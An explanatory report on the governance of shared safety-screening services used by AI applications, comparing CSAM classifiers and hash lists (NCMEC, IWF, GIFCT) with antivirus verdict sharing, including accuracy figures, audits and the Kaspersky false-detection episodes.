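# Governing safety screening services that many AI applications share

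## How AI applications use outside safety screening

Safety screening automatically checks what users send to an AI application and what the application sends back. The deployer, the company or person that offers the application, usually builds it on someone else's model and often gets the screening from outside too. A screening provider may supply lists of known prohibited material, models that score new material, or verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe". A request to a small company's chatbot can therefore pass through the systems of three organisations before the user reads an answer.

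Outside screening gives small deployers protection that they could not build alone, but it also makes otherwise unrelated applications depend on the same component. When a provider's model misclassifies a certain kind of picture, it does so for every customer, which produces correlated errors across applications. An outage, a careless data practice or a policy change also affects every customer. Governing shared screening means deciding who may set its rules, who can inspect it and who must correct its mistakes. Those decisions depend first on which part of the work each party does.

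### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of a photo-editing application uploads a picture and types an instruction. The deployer's server receives both and runs the input check. It may compute a hash of the picture, a short string that identifies a file without the file itself being shared, and check it against a hash list of known prohibited images. It may also send the picture and the instruction to a classifier, a model that scores how likely new content is to break a rule. The deployer chooses which of these checks to run, but the provider has already decided, for all its customers, what the list contains and what the classifier was trained to treat as a violation.

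If the request passes, the server forwards it to the model. Model developers have their own safeguards too, such as writing usage policies, watching for abuse and training their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, states that those companies are responsible for their users' compliance with the law. In it, OpenAI also asks them to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, to their requests. The code lets OpenAI trace misuse to one user, which lowers the risk that the user's conduct disrupts access for the whole application.

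The edited picture then goes through an output check, because a harmless-looking instruction can still yield a prohibited image. The deployer can then deliver the result, withhold it, pass it to a human reviewer or close the account, and it logs the decision. Runway, which makes AI video tools, describes a similar process in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. It compares uploads with hash databases, runs a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and uses further classifiers to detect attempts to create such material. It bans offenders and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives such reports.

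OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores text and images for harmful content and leaves the deployer to decide when to screen and what to do with the results. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model in September 2024 and described it as more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. A deployer can submit an item by itself or, according to OpenAI, request scores along with a generated response. With the second option, the results for both input and output arrive with the response, so the deployer can still hide the response but cannot stop the request from reaching the model.

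The screening service may also return an error instead of a verdict. OpenAI's sample code halts when that happens, so an application that copied it would fail closed, blocking everything while screening is unavailable. If a deployer changed a couple of lines, the application would fail open and let everything through. OpenAI's service works identically in both cases, so the application's code determines what happens to users when screening fails.

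### What a provider can supply

The simplest product is a hash list. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so image screening relies on perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The deployer needs both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list to match against, such as one from NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. OpenAI's guide warns that not every service offers both. A list can find only images that someone has already identified, so it misses newly made abuse images.

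To screen new material, a deployer can send it over the network to a provider, which runs a classifier and returns a score. OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Google's Content Safety API both work this way. According to WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*, Google's API ranks images and videos by how urgently a person should review them, and Google gives it free to qualifying partners. Cloud companies sell filters alongside the models they host. Microsoft has offered Azure AI Content Safety since 2023, and Amazon has offered Bedrock Guardrails since 2024. Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps inspects prompts in the network before they reach the deployer's own server.

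All of these require the deployer to send its users' content to another company. Some providers limit what they keep. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier that the company, which sells moderation models, built with the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Hive converts each image or video into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents it), permanently deletes the original, and classifies the embedding.

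The deployer can instead run a classifier on its own machines. The catalogue *Functional Mapping of the Safety Tooling Landscape* includes several that anyone can download, among them Meta's Llama Guard, Google DeepMind's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. Thorn also offers a self-hosted version of its Safer product, which its *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* advertises as a way to share only limited data. Self-hosting keeps user content on the deployer's machines and removes the dependence on the provider's servers. It does not reduce correlated errors, because two deployers that run the same version of Llama Guard with the same settings will get the same wrong answers.

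Signal sharing deals with people, whereas lists and classifiers deal with content. Companies tell each other about accounts, links or behaviour that they have connected with abuse. The main example in child safety is Lantern, a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance. OpenAI began taking part in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Signals are shared so that a deployer can have reason to examine a user who has so far done nothing wrong on its own service, and for the same reason they need more care than a list of pictures.

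One provider may sell several of these services. Thorn, for example, markets hash matching and classifiers to AI companies for screening a model's training data, inputs and outputs.

### Thresholds, wrong blocks and misses

A classifier returns a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the application treats an item as a match. Perceptual hashing also requires a threshold, but for the distance between two hashes. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100,000 uploaded images are prohibited.

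| Threshold | Prohibited, blocked | Prohibited, passed (misses) | Permitted, blocked (wrong blocks) | Permitted, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 98,901 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 99,800 |

At the lower threshold, the classifier finds 90% of the prohibited images, a share called recall. But only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Raising the threshold increases precision to 41% but misses 20 more prohibited images. Which setting is better depends on what happens after an image is flagged. Human reviewers can handle many false alarms if they have enough time, but an automatic ban at 8% precision would block eleven permitted images for every prohibited one.

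Precision also depends on how rare the prohibited material is. On a test set of 500 prohibited and 500 permitted images, the same classifier at the same lower threshold flags 450 of the prohibited images and 5 of the permitted ones, for a precision of 99%, compared with 8% on live traffic. A provider's published precision is therefore of little use to a deployer that does not know the mix of images used to measure it.

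Many deployers set their own thresholds, but they are only partly independent of one another because they all rely on the provider's classifier to rank content. If the classifier gives a harmless family photograph a higher score than a real abuse image, any threshold that flags the abuse image will also flag the photograph.

### OpenAI's CSAM image classifier

The best-documented recent example of shared screening is the image classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026 and announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It estimates whether an image that is not on any hash list may be CSAM, and it gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate it. OpenAI's older moderation endpoint cannot do this because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI also tells deployers not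 to send suspected CSAM to that endpoint.

The new tool is free, but organisations must apply to use it. To be approved, they need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools, is a launch partner, and its free review software, Coop, handles both the review and the reporting.

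OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer of them than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number in 52 flags instead of 100 would make each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of "about twice". The main benefit is that reviewers would see fewer innocent images. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

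Three early partners also gave figures, but these should not be compared because they measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which reflects the company's enforcement rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall on one kind of material. Newsroom America reported all three figures from OpenAI's own release.

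A model card, which describes how a model was made, how it performed in tests and where it falls short, is more useful to a deployer. OpenAI (2026) published one on the same day, and ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. It breaks down results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, drew attention to the worst of these results. The main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. That means it missed roughly 39 in 100 images in the first group, against 10 to 16 in 100 in the others.

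Rodriguez and colleagues rightly caution that the gap will carry over to real use only if the test set resembles real cases. They add that nobody can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no model cards. One co-author, Camille François, works at ROOST, a partner in the launch, so some of the praise for OpenAI's openness comes from a partner, but the unflattering numbers come from OpenAI itself.

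The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the tool on video. Any application that adopts the classifier will have the same weaknesses. A legal obstacle, which also explains much of this market, would make it hard for the application's developer to measure them.

### Why deployers buy or borrow screening

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so most deployers cannot lawfully collect examples to train their own classifier or to test one they have bought. OpenAI could train and test a classifier only because its partnership with NCMEC gave it access to controlled data from past cases.

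Companies use outside screening for other content for more ordinary reasons. Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, trace how online platforms came to depend on outside suppliers. In the mid-2010s, start-ups, often founded by former employees of the largest platforms, began selling automated detection to other platforms. They struggled because customers wanted classifiers tuned to their own rules but had little money to pay for them. Large language models eased that problem in the early 2020s because one model can apply a new rule from a plain-language description. For a young company, buying classifiers and review tools is now much quicker than hiring engineers to build them.

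A provider with many customers, or a signal-sharing programme, may also recognise an abuser who moves from one application to the next and looks new to each deployer. This advantage grows with the number of companies that take part, which favours a few large providers or programmes.

New laws are a weaker reason to use outside screening than they may seem. Founders of companies that sell moderation software told Wright that the European Union's Digital Services Act had brought them fewer customers than many people expected. As of mid-2025, smaller platforms were mostly paying for consultants and audits, and concentrating on filing the right paperwork on time. The laws do create what Shulruff and colleagues call a "compliance floor" of records, reports to regulators and appeals, which companies once handled ad hoc.

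Shulruff and colleagues weigh these attractions against several drawbacks of buying: less room to customise, possible problems with data security and privacy, and one more thing that can break. The drawbacks grow over time, because once a deployer's appeals, reports and review queues all run on a supplier's software, the deployer has to rebuild them to leave that supplier.

### How concentrated the supply is

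Few classifiers are available for finding unknown CSAM. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful" of opaque ones. The number of independent options may be even smaller, because the suppliers use one another's technology. Hive's classifier is a joint product with Thorn, so a deployer that buys from both to get a second opinion may get the same one twice. OpenAI, now a provider itself, was using Thorn's hash library and CSAM classifier on its own uploads in September 2025, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, and its guide for developers still recommends Thorn's tools. Thorn's website also displays the logos of Vimeo, Patreon, Stability AI, Slack and Bluesky.

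The market for screening prompts and text looks more open. The *Functional Mapping* catalogue lists dozens of tools from many makers, and a good number are free. But it doesn't count customers, so most of the traffic could still go to two or three of the tools. Shulruff and colleagues warn that a handful of companies could come to shape safety work across the industry, but neither work gives market shares or the number of AI applications that depend on any one provider.

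Larger firms have been buying safety screening companies. Shulruff and colleagues report that most of the surviving moderation start-ups from the mid-2010s ended up owned by platforms or later suppliers. Security companies then began buying start-ups that screen AI prompts and outputs. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, F5 bought CalypsoAI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera.

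The drawbacks of relying on a few suppliers have to be weighed against having no screening at all, which is the realistic alternative to a shared classifier for many small deployers. ROOST points out that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It blames tools that have been expensive, poorly documented and hard to get.

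### Two older systems for comparison

Shared screening of AI applications is young, and most of its failures have yet to happen or become public. Two similar systems have longer records. Companies have for years pooled hashes of CSAM and, through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, of terrorist content. Antivirus companies have for decades shared samples of malicious software and consulted one another's verdicts. In both systems, many organisations act on judgments they did not make and often cannot inspect. SentinelOne and Check Point sell both AI screening and protection against malicious software, so the antivirus comparison is partly between two product lines of the same firms.

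The comparison is weakest where screening requires judgment. Hash lists, and to a large extent antivirus products, recognise items that someone has already examined. An AI classifier has to assess new text, and the right answer often depends on context that the text doesn't contain. For example, a question about lethal doses means one thing in an application for pharmacists and another in a companion chatbot for teenagers. Mistakes are also harder to fix in a classifier. Someone can correct a hash list by deleting the wrong entry, and the correction reaches everyone who updates their copy. A classifier has no such entry to delete, and a provider that retrains the model to fix one mistake may change the results for many other sentences, in applications whose owners had no complaint.

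## How hash-sharing databases are filled, used and corrected

A wrong entry in a hash list is easy to delete once someone has found it. The list holds only strings of digits, so a person has to look at the original picture or video to judge whether an entry belongs there. Who can do that depends on who filled the list. Trained analysts at child-safety hotlines assess each item before they add it, while member companies of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) add items themselves under shared criteria. Even a list with no wrong entries can cause wrong blocks, because perceptual matching also accepts pictures that are only similar to a listed one.

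### How perceptual matching works

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to a four-by-four grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a 16-bit hash. Compressing or resizing the picture barely changes which squares are brighter than average, so nearly all the bits stay the same.

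To compare two hashes, the software counts the bits that differ. If the count is no higher than the threshold, it treats the pictures as a match. Suppose a list contains one prohibited image, with the hash 1011 0010 1110 0101, and users upload three pictures.

| Uploaded picture | Hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy of the prohibited image | 1011 0110 1110 0001 | 2 |
| Harmless holiday photograph | 1001 0010 0110 1100 | 4 |
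| Heavily cropped copy of the prohibited image | 0011 1010 1100 0110 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2, the software catches the compressed copy and misses the cropped one. With a threshold of 4, it also wrongly blocks the holiday photograph and still misses the cropped copy. With a threshold of 5, it catches both copies but still blocks the photograph. No threshold gets all three images right. Raising the threshold can only add matches, so misses fall or stay the same while wrong blocks rise or stay the same.

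Real hashes are much longer than 16 bits because hashes that short would match by chance too often. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes, and 137 of them (1 + 16 + 120) lie within two bits of any given hash. If harmless pictures had random hashes, one listed image would wrongly match about 0.2% of them at a threshold of 2, and 3.8% at a threshold of 4. A list of 1,000 random entries would match almost nine in ten harmless pictures even at a threshold of 2. Meta's PDQ has 256 bits, which makes chance matches far rarer. But the hashes of real pictures are not random, and two photographs with a similar layout of light and dark can still have similar hashes.

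The best-known perceptual hash in child protection is PhotoDNA. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, Microsoft co-developed it and offers it to qualified organisations, Google limits its video-matching tool to certain partners, and Meta released PDQ and a video equivalent as open source. Software cannot compare a PhotoDNA hash with a PDQ hash, and only someone with the original file can compute the other. The hash lists a deployer can use therefore depend on its choice of software. Videos were a particular problem because companies lacked standard support for one another's formats. In 2022 the Tech Coalition, the industry alliance behind Lantern, began a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to address this. Its *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that the project has helped companies hash and detect more than 750,000 abuse videos.

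### Lists that analysts fill

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) builds its hash list from material its analysts assess. In 2025, it assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 (69%) contained or led to child sexual abuse material. It added 317,101 images and videos to the list that year. According to its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, the IWF has verified and graded every hash it contributes. Companies can get its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform, and IWF members can also get other formats directly.

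NCMEC uses the US federal legal definition of child pornography for its own list. It also runs two exchanges for other organisations' hashes, one for nonprofits and one for companies. On a page published by Google, NCMEC said the nonprofit exchange held more than five million hashes of "triple-vetted" material. Platforms use the company exchange to share hashes of suspected material. A deployer that uses "NCMEC hashes" needs to know which collection it has loaded, because different people have checked the entries in each.

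Even organisations that employ trained reviewers check entries differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares five anonymised organisations that keep databases of abuse or terrorist material. Two require three reviewers to agree on every item. A third, with more than ten million hashes, went from three reviewers to two after an internal evaluation found little benefit in the extra check. A fourth varies the number with the content, and always uses several reviewers for material showing older teenagers. The fifth prescribes no procedure and lets its member organisations add hashes directly.

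Rottier also tested how often experienced reviewers agree. Two reviewers from the Dutch National Police sorted 2,031 images and videos into CSAM, animal pornography and other material. When neither could see earlier votes, they agreed on 89.4% of the items. At least one of them chose CSAM for 983 items, and they disagreed on 120 of those, about one in eight. In a second round, the later reviewer could see earlier votes, and agreement rose to 97.1%.

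The two rounds used different items, which may explain part of the rise. A reviewer who sees a colleague's answer may also follow it, so three matching votes are stronger evidence when each reviewer voted blind. The reviewers later discussed 49 items with Rottier, including many they had disagreed on. They had often judged a person's age differently, and some images looked illegal only to a reviewer who recognised the known series they came from. More training will not remove all such disagreements, because a single blurred picture may not show enough to settle the person's age.

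### The outside audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC is the only keeper of these lists to have published an outside check of every entry. It hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large firms, to compare all 538,922 images and videos behind its list with the federal definition. Each item received two independent reviews. Concentrix (2024) reported 59 exceptions, about one in 9,100. Its moderators judged that 50 did not meet the definition. Another five were cartoons or anime, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 within five business days.

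This is good evidence that the list contains very few gross errors, but weaker evidence about borderline ones. Nine moderators completed nearly 1.08 million reviews between 16 October and 8 December 2023, and spent 40% to 65% of their working time reviewing. If all nine worked 40-hour weeks throughout, they averaged roughly four to six seconds per review. Videos made up 60% of the items. At that speed a moderator would notice a beach photograph, but would have little time to reconsider the age of a teenager. Concentrix did not report how often its two reviews of an item disagreed, which would have shown how many cases were close.

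According to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*, Concentrix did the audit for free, and NCMEC trained the moderators to use its systems but did not intervene once they began. The audit covered only NCMEC's own list, so its error rate does not apply to hashes that other organisations share through NCMEC. The rate also does not measure how often a platform wrongly blocks content, which depends on the matching software and its threshold as well. Concentrix described the work as the first audit of any CSAM hash list. Outside inspectors review the IWF's hotline work from time to time, but these reviews are not item-by-item audits of a whole list.

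### An item's path through the GIFCT database

GIFCT began in 2017 with four companies and had 33 member platforms by the end of 2024. Suppose a member finds a propaganda video on its service. The company computes the video's hash and decides whether the video fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the criteria for what belongs in the database. These criteria, which GIFCT has widened several times, are based on both who produced the content and what kind of violence or incitement it involves. If the company thinks the video fits, it adds the hash to the database and labels it. No other company has to approve the entry, and GIFCT never receives the video.

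GIFCT (2022) described the database as of late 2022, GIFCT (2024) described it as of the end of 2023, and GIFCT's report for 2024 added another year. All figures are approximate.

| | Late 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 390,000 | 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 290,000 | 330,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 96,000 | 78,000 |
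| Hashes with member feedback | 1.6% | 2% | 2% |

There are more hashes than items because GIFCT counts near-identical copies as one item. In its report for 2024, GIFCT said the latest total was 38,000 higher than in 2023. The increase was 18,000 by its own figure for the end of 2023, and 38,000 matches the difference from 2022. Nobody outside the membership could have found this small error by counting the entries.

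At the end of 2024, about 91% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour involved. Among those labels, GIFCT gave these shares:

- Glorification of terrorist acts: 75.94%
- Graphic violence: 16.65%
- Recruitment and instruction: 5.27%
- Imminent credible threats: 2.14%

About 13% of all hashes also had a label that tied them to a particular attack.

The most common label also requires a good deal of interpretation. One expert Rottier interviewed asked whether people who post birthday wishes for Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, are glorifying a terrorist crime. GIFCT narrows the problem by including the producer in its criteria, so an ordinary user's birthday message would not normally qualify. Companies still have to decide which producers are terrorist or violent extremist entities, and GIFCT reported that most disputes over whether an item belonged in the database were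 about this decision.

Once a hash is in the database, other members can record whether they agree with the entry and its labels, and everyone with access can see their responses. For about 98% of the hashes, though, only the company that added the hash has recorded a judgment.

The available feedback is hard to interpret. In 2022, members had given feedback on 34,014 hashes, and it indicated that the content of about 2,000 of them (6%) did not fit the taxonomy. A year later, GIFCT put such disagreement at less than 0.01% of the roughly 45,000 hashes with feedback, or fewer than five. GIFCT did not explain the drop alongside the figures. Members may have removed the disputed hashes, or GIFCT may have changed how it counted. GIFCT had warned against applying the 2022 rate to the whole database, because members do not choose at random which hashes to comment on.

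When another member finds a match on its service, it decides under its own rules what to do with the content. If it thinks the entry is wrong, it can say so through the feedback tool, and the company that added the hash can review it. In 2022, such feedback led a company to remove two hashes of a harmless music video. Companies also remove hashes after reviewing their own entries, or because extremists have started or stopped using a piece of content. Other members see the removal the next time they access the database.

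Some entries can no longer be checked, because companies delete content they have taken down once their retention periods end, and GIFCT never had a copy. Some companies remove a hash when they no longer have the content, but GIFCT's general policy is to keep hashes so that members can recognise the content if it reappears. A new match would supply a copy to examine, if the platform has a person look at it before acting.

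### Whether matches lead to automatic removal

GIFCT has repeatedly said in its annual reports that adding a hash to its database triggers no direct or automatic action on another member's platform. This describes the database accurately, because members query it and, as GIFCT added in 2022, each must deliberately select the hashes it wants to use. A mistaken upload by one company therefore cannot by itself delete anything at another.

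GIFCT's statement does not cover what members' own systems do after a match. A company could select every hash with a certain label and write software that deletes any matching upload within a second without making the statement false. GIFCT says that it does not dictate how members use hashes or enforce their own rules. It does require members to follow a code of conduct and applicants to have a way of handling users' appeals.

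Outsiders know about members' practice mostly in general terms. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion about the human rights risks of shared hashes and signals. Participants described such systems as often highly or partly automated, with little room for human review, and said that affected users may get no explanation or recourse. These views concern hash and signal systems in general, and the paper gives no counts for GIFCT or any of its members. Participants also noted that small platforms have less capacity to review flagged material. This matters for AI applications, since a small deployer may turn to a shared list because it has no reviewers of its own.

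To test how far members rely on automation, an outsider would need to know how many matches each member gets, how many a person reviews before the member acts, and how many decisions the member later reverses. In 2021, a human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility recommended developing measures of how members use the database. In 2022, GIFCT listed that recommendation as something to consider in 2023. Its reports for 2023 and 2024 describe the database's contents in detail, but their sections on hash sharing give no count of matches or removals on members' platforms. In *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, the advocacy group Counter Extremism Project made a similar complaint about an early training session. Outsiders currently cannot tell how many members use the optional safeguard that GIFCT's statement describes.

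### Checks of the GIFCT database

GIFCT cannot audit the entries because it has no access to the content. In 2022 it asked several members to recheck random samples of the hashes they had added. The samples included hashes of material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, hashes from responses to particular attacks, and hashes that another member had disputed. The companies reported no significant quality errors. They found a "very small number" of wrong labels and even fewer entries that did not meet the taxonomy, and they corrected or removed these. Errors were slightly more common among hashes with feedback from another member, which suggests that the feedback tool helps identify real problems.

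This exercise is much weaker evidence than the audit of NCMEC's list. The companies assessed their own work, and GIFCT published neither the size of the samples nor an error rate. The companies could not check every hash they sampled because some of the content was no longer available.

In 2024, GIFCT carried out a broader review through a working group led by researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October to review the criteria for inclusion, identify gaps and suggest expansions. The researchers consulted member platforms and experts from six government and civil society organisations. Their report covers the state of the database, how members use it and how well it works.

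GIFCT (2025) said that the START review had produced concrete recommendations on transparency and accuracy, and that it would carry them out during 2025. In its report for 2024, GIFCT also cited the group's findings and promised to address whatever keeps members from giving feedback. That is a sensible priority, since about 98% of hashes have no feedback. But GIFCT's accounts describe consultation about criteria and use, and they mention neither a sample of entries nor an error rate, so the review cannot be compared with the one-in-9,100 figure for NCMEC.

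### Why outsiders can rarely inspect the lists

The main obstacle to testing a CSAM hash list is the law on possession. The Concentrix moderators could examine the images only at NCMEC's secure facility in Rochester, New York, after fingerprint-based background checks. Academics and journalists cannot take a sample away, and neither can a deployer that wants to test the list before relying on it.

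For terrorist material, the obstacle to outside checks is mostly GIFCT's own rules. Only member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, which excludes researchers, civil society groups, governments and non-member companies. There is good reason to exclude governments, since participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion warned that state involvement could turn such databases into tools of censorship. GIFCT received no formal government requests for data in the periods covered by its 2022 and 2023 reports. But the rule also excludes people who would only want to measure the database's errors.

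Letting researchers run queries against the database would be more useful than letting them download the hashes, which would not help much without the content. A researcher could hash a large collection of lawful news footage and count how many items matched, which would reveal some wrong entries without anyone opening the originals. But a propagandist with the same access could keep editing a video until it no longer matched, so GIFCT would have to choose who may run queries and limit how many they run.

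Publishing a list of CSAM hashes would also expose the children in those images again if someone could recover even a rough picture from a perceptual hash. In 2022, GIFCT wrote that nobody could reverse-engineer a hash to recreate the content. It described this as "extremely difficult" in its next two annual reports, although it also repeated the absolute claim in the 2023 report's passage on law enforcement requests.

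## How antivirus companies share and copy verdicts

Antivirus companies can check one another's verdicts far more easily than users of a hash list can check its entries. Holding malicious software for research is generally lawful, and companies exchange samples of it every day. But some companies have copied their rivals' verdicts without examining the files. Researchers know a good deal about this copying because VirusTotal, a Google service, displays the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines side by side.

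### From one sample to every customer

A verdict begins with a sample, a copy of a suspicious file that an antivirus company receives from a customer, another company or a public service. The company's software compares the sample with known malware, inspects its code and may run it on an isolated machine to see what it does. Human analysts examine only some samples. The Slovak antivirus company ESET wrote in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) that companies were already receiving tens of thousands of samples a day and had to automate as much as possible.

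If the file looks malicious, the company writes a detection rule. A narrow rule, called a signature, matches one file or its close variants, while a broader rule, called a heuristic, matches features that malware often has. A careful company then tests the new rule on a large collection of clean files. The company either sends the rule to customers in an update or keeps it on its own servers and answers queries from customers' computers with what is called a cloud verdict.

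Antivirus companies share and copy verdicts quickly. The Chinese company Antiy (2023) reported updating its engine's database 84 times in the first week of July 2023, adding 63,160 detection rules. Faulty updates spread just as fast, and in July 2024 one from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

### What VirusTotal does with a file

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal. The service first looks for a stored report on a file with the same hash and, if it finds none, sends the file to 71 outside security companies, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). The research institute IMDEA Software (2023) described a study of VirusTotal's traffic in the year ending in December 2021, which covered 328 million reports on 235 million files. VirusTotal's paying customers can download uploaded files, including confidential documents,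 and some uploaders don't realise this.

VirusTotal reports a count of detections, such as "34/72", rather than an overall verdict, and leaves users to decide how many are enough, according to *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of Android malware data. A single detection may mean very little. *DomainHarvester* (2024) examined VirusTotal's results for web domains and found that three engines accounted for most of the wrong detections.

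The service also sends samples back to the companies whose engines may have missed them. This helps a company close gaps in its protection, but the company also learns that its rivals have flagged a file that it has not. It can then analyse the file, or save money by adding a detection without analysing it.

### Why separate engines agree

Two engines may agree because both are right. They may also belong to the same company, as Avast and AVG have since 2016, or one company may license the other's engine. Companies also buy the same lists of threats, exchange samples and copy verdicts. A user who sees five detections on VirusTotal usually cannot tell why the engines agree.

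Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, tried to find out how much of the agreement between engines comes from direct links, such as copying and licensing. Using 25.1 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, they calculated how often each pair among 93 engines gave the same verdict on a file. They then broke the resulting table into simple patterns, each of which gives every engine a single weight. These patterns accounted for about 61% of the agreement. Joyce and colleagues attribute this share to direct links and conclude that such links explain less than many people had assumed.

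Two good engines that independently recognise the same malware would also agree often and could produce the same kind of pattern, so the 61% does not estimate how many verdicts companies copied. The trend over time is more informative. When Joyce and colleagues analysed each month separately, the patterns explained a slowly growing share of the agreement. Before 2009, about half of that share came from patterns other than the largest one, but by 2014 their contribution was negligible. Joyce and colleagues suggest that information once shared within separate groups of companies had come to circulate through the whole industry.

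### Kaspersky's experiment

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to label it malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then ran a larger version of the test, described in *On the way to better testing* on its research blog, Securelist. It made 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. After ten days, products from up to 14 other companies flagged the ten mislabelled files. Kaspersky presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and gave them the files to test.

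ESET, whose product had not flagged any of the files, objected that the headline numbers exaggerated the problem. On WeLiveSecurity, it pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten, and one company's online scanner had called the files "suspicious" rather than malicious. Some products might also have reacted to an unusual feature of the files themselves. At least two later flagged a trivial program built with the same tools and settings.

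Kaspersky could have answered part of this objection with results for the ten files it had not mislabelled. If other engines did not flag those files, the false labels must have caused the detections of the other ten. Kaspersky's account gives no results for them, and the company concedes that aggressive heuristics probably caused some of the detections. Still, the magazine's single file had already received more than 20 detections, and even ESET accepted that wrong verdicts could cascade if companies failed to check samples.

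Kaspersky blamed product tests for the copying. Magazines wanted cheap tests with as many as a million samples. Testers couldn't check that many by hand, so they judged many of the files by where they came from and how many scanners flagged them. If several engines wrongly flagged a clean file, an engine that correctly passed it lost marks, so a company could improve its score by copying its rivals' mistakes.

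Another Russian company, Dr.Web, got a similar result without mislabelling anything. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half did a week later. Sharov recalled this more than three years later and published no data, so his account adds only a little to the evidence from Kaspersky's test.

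Kurt Wismer, a reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article, defended the followers. He argued that companies that trust one another can divide the samples between them, while checking every rival's verdict duplicates work. This is a reasonable way to share a workload that no company can handle alone, but VirusTotal's users then count the detections as separate opinions.

### Doctored files and the 2015 allegation

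By 2012, someone was deliberately exploiting this trust. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) described an attack on his company. For several months, the company received slightly altered copies of legitimate programs, including the client for the Steam gaming platform, through VirusTotal and other channels. The attackers had inserted malicious code where automatic systems were likely to look for it. Kaspersky's systems correctly classified these copies as malicious and stored them. When the original developers released new versions of their programs, the systems blocked those too because they closely resembled the stored copies.

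Microsoft had the same problem in March 2013, when its antivirus product quarantined harmless printer code. Its research director, Dennis Batchelder, needed about six hours to trace the error to a doctored file, and his team later found thousands more. AVG received waves of such files for about four years. Several companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew but could not identify who was responsible.

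In August 2015, Reuters reported accusations against Kaspersky itself by two anonymous former employees, in a story that iTnews ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. They said that for more than a decade the company had tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. Its researchers had allegedly studied competitors' products, put malicious code into common software and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. The former employees also said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his product.

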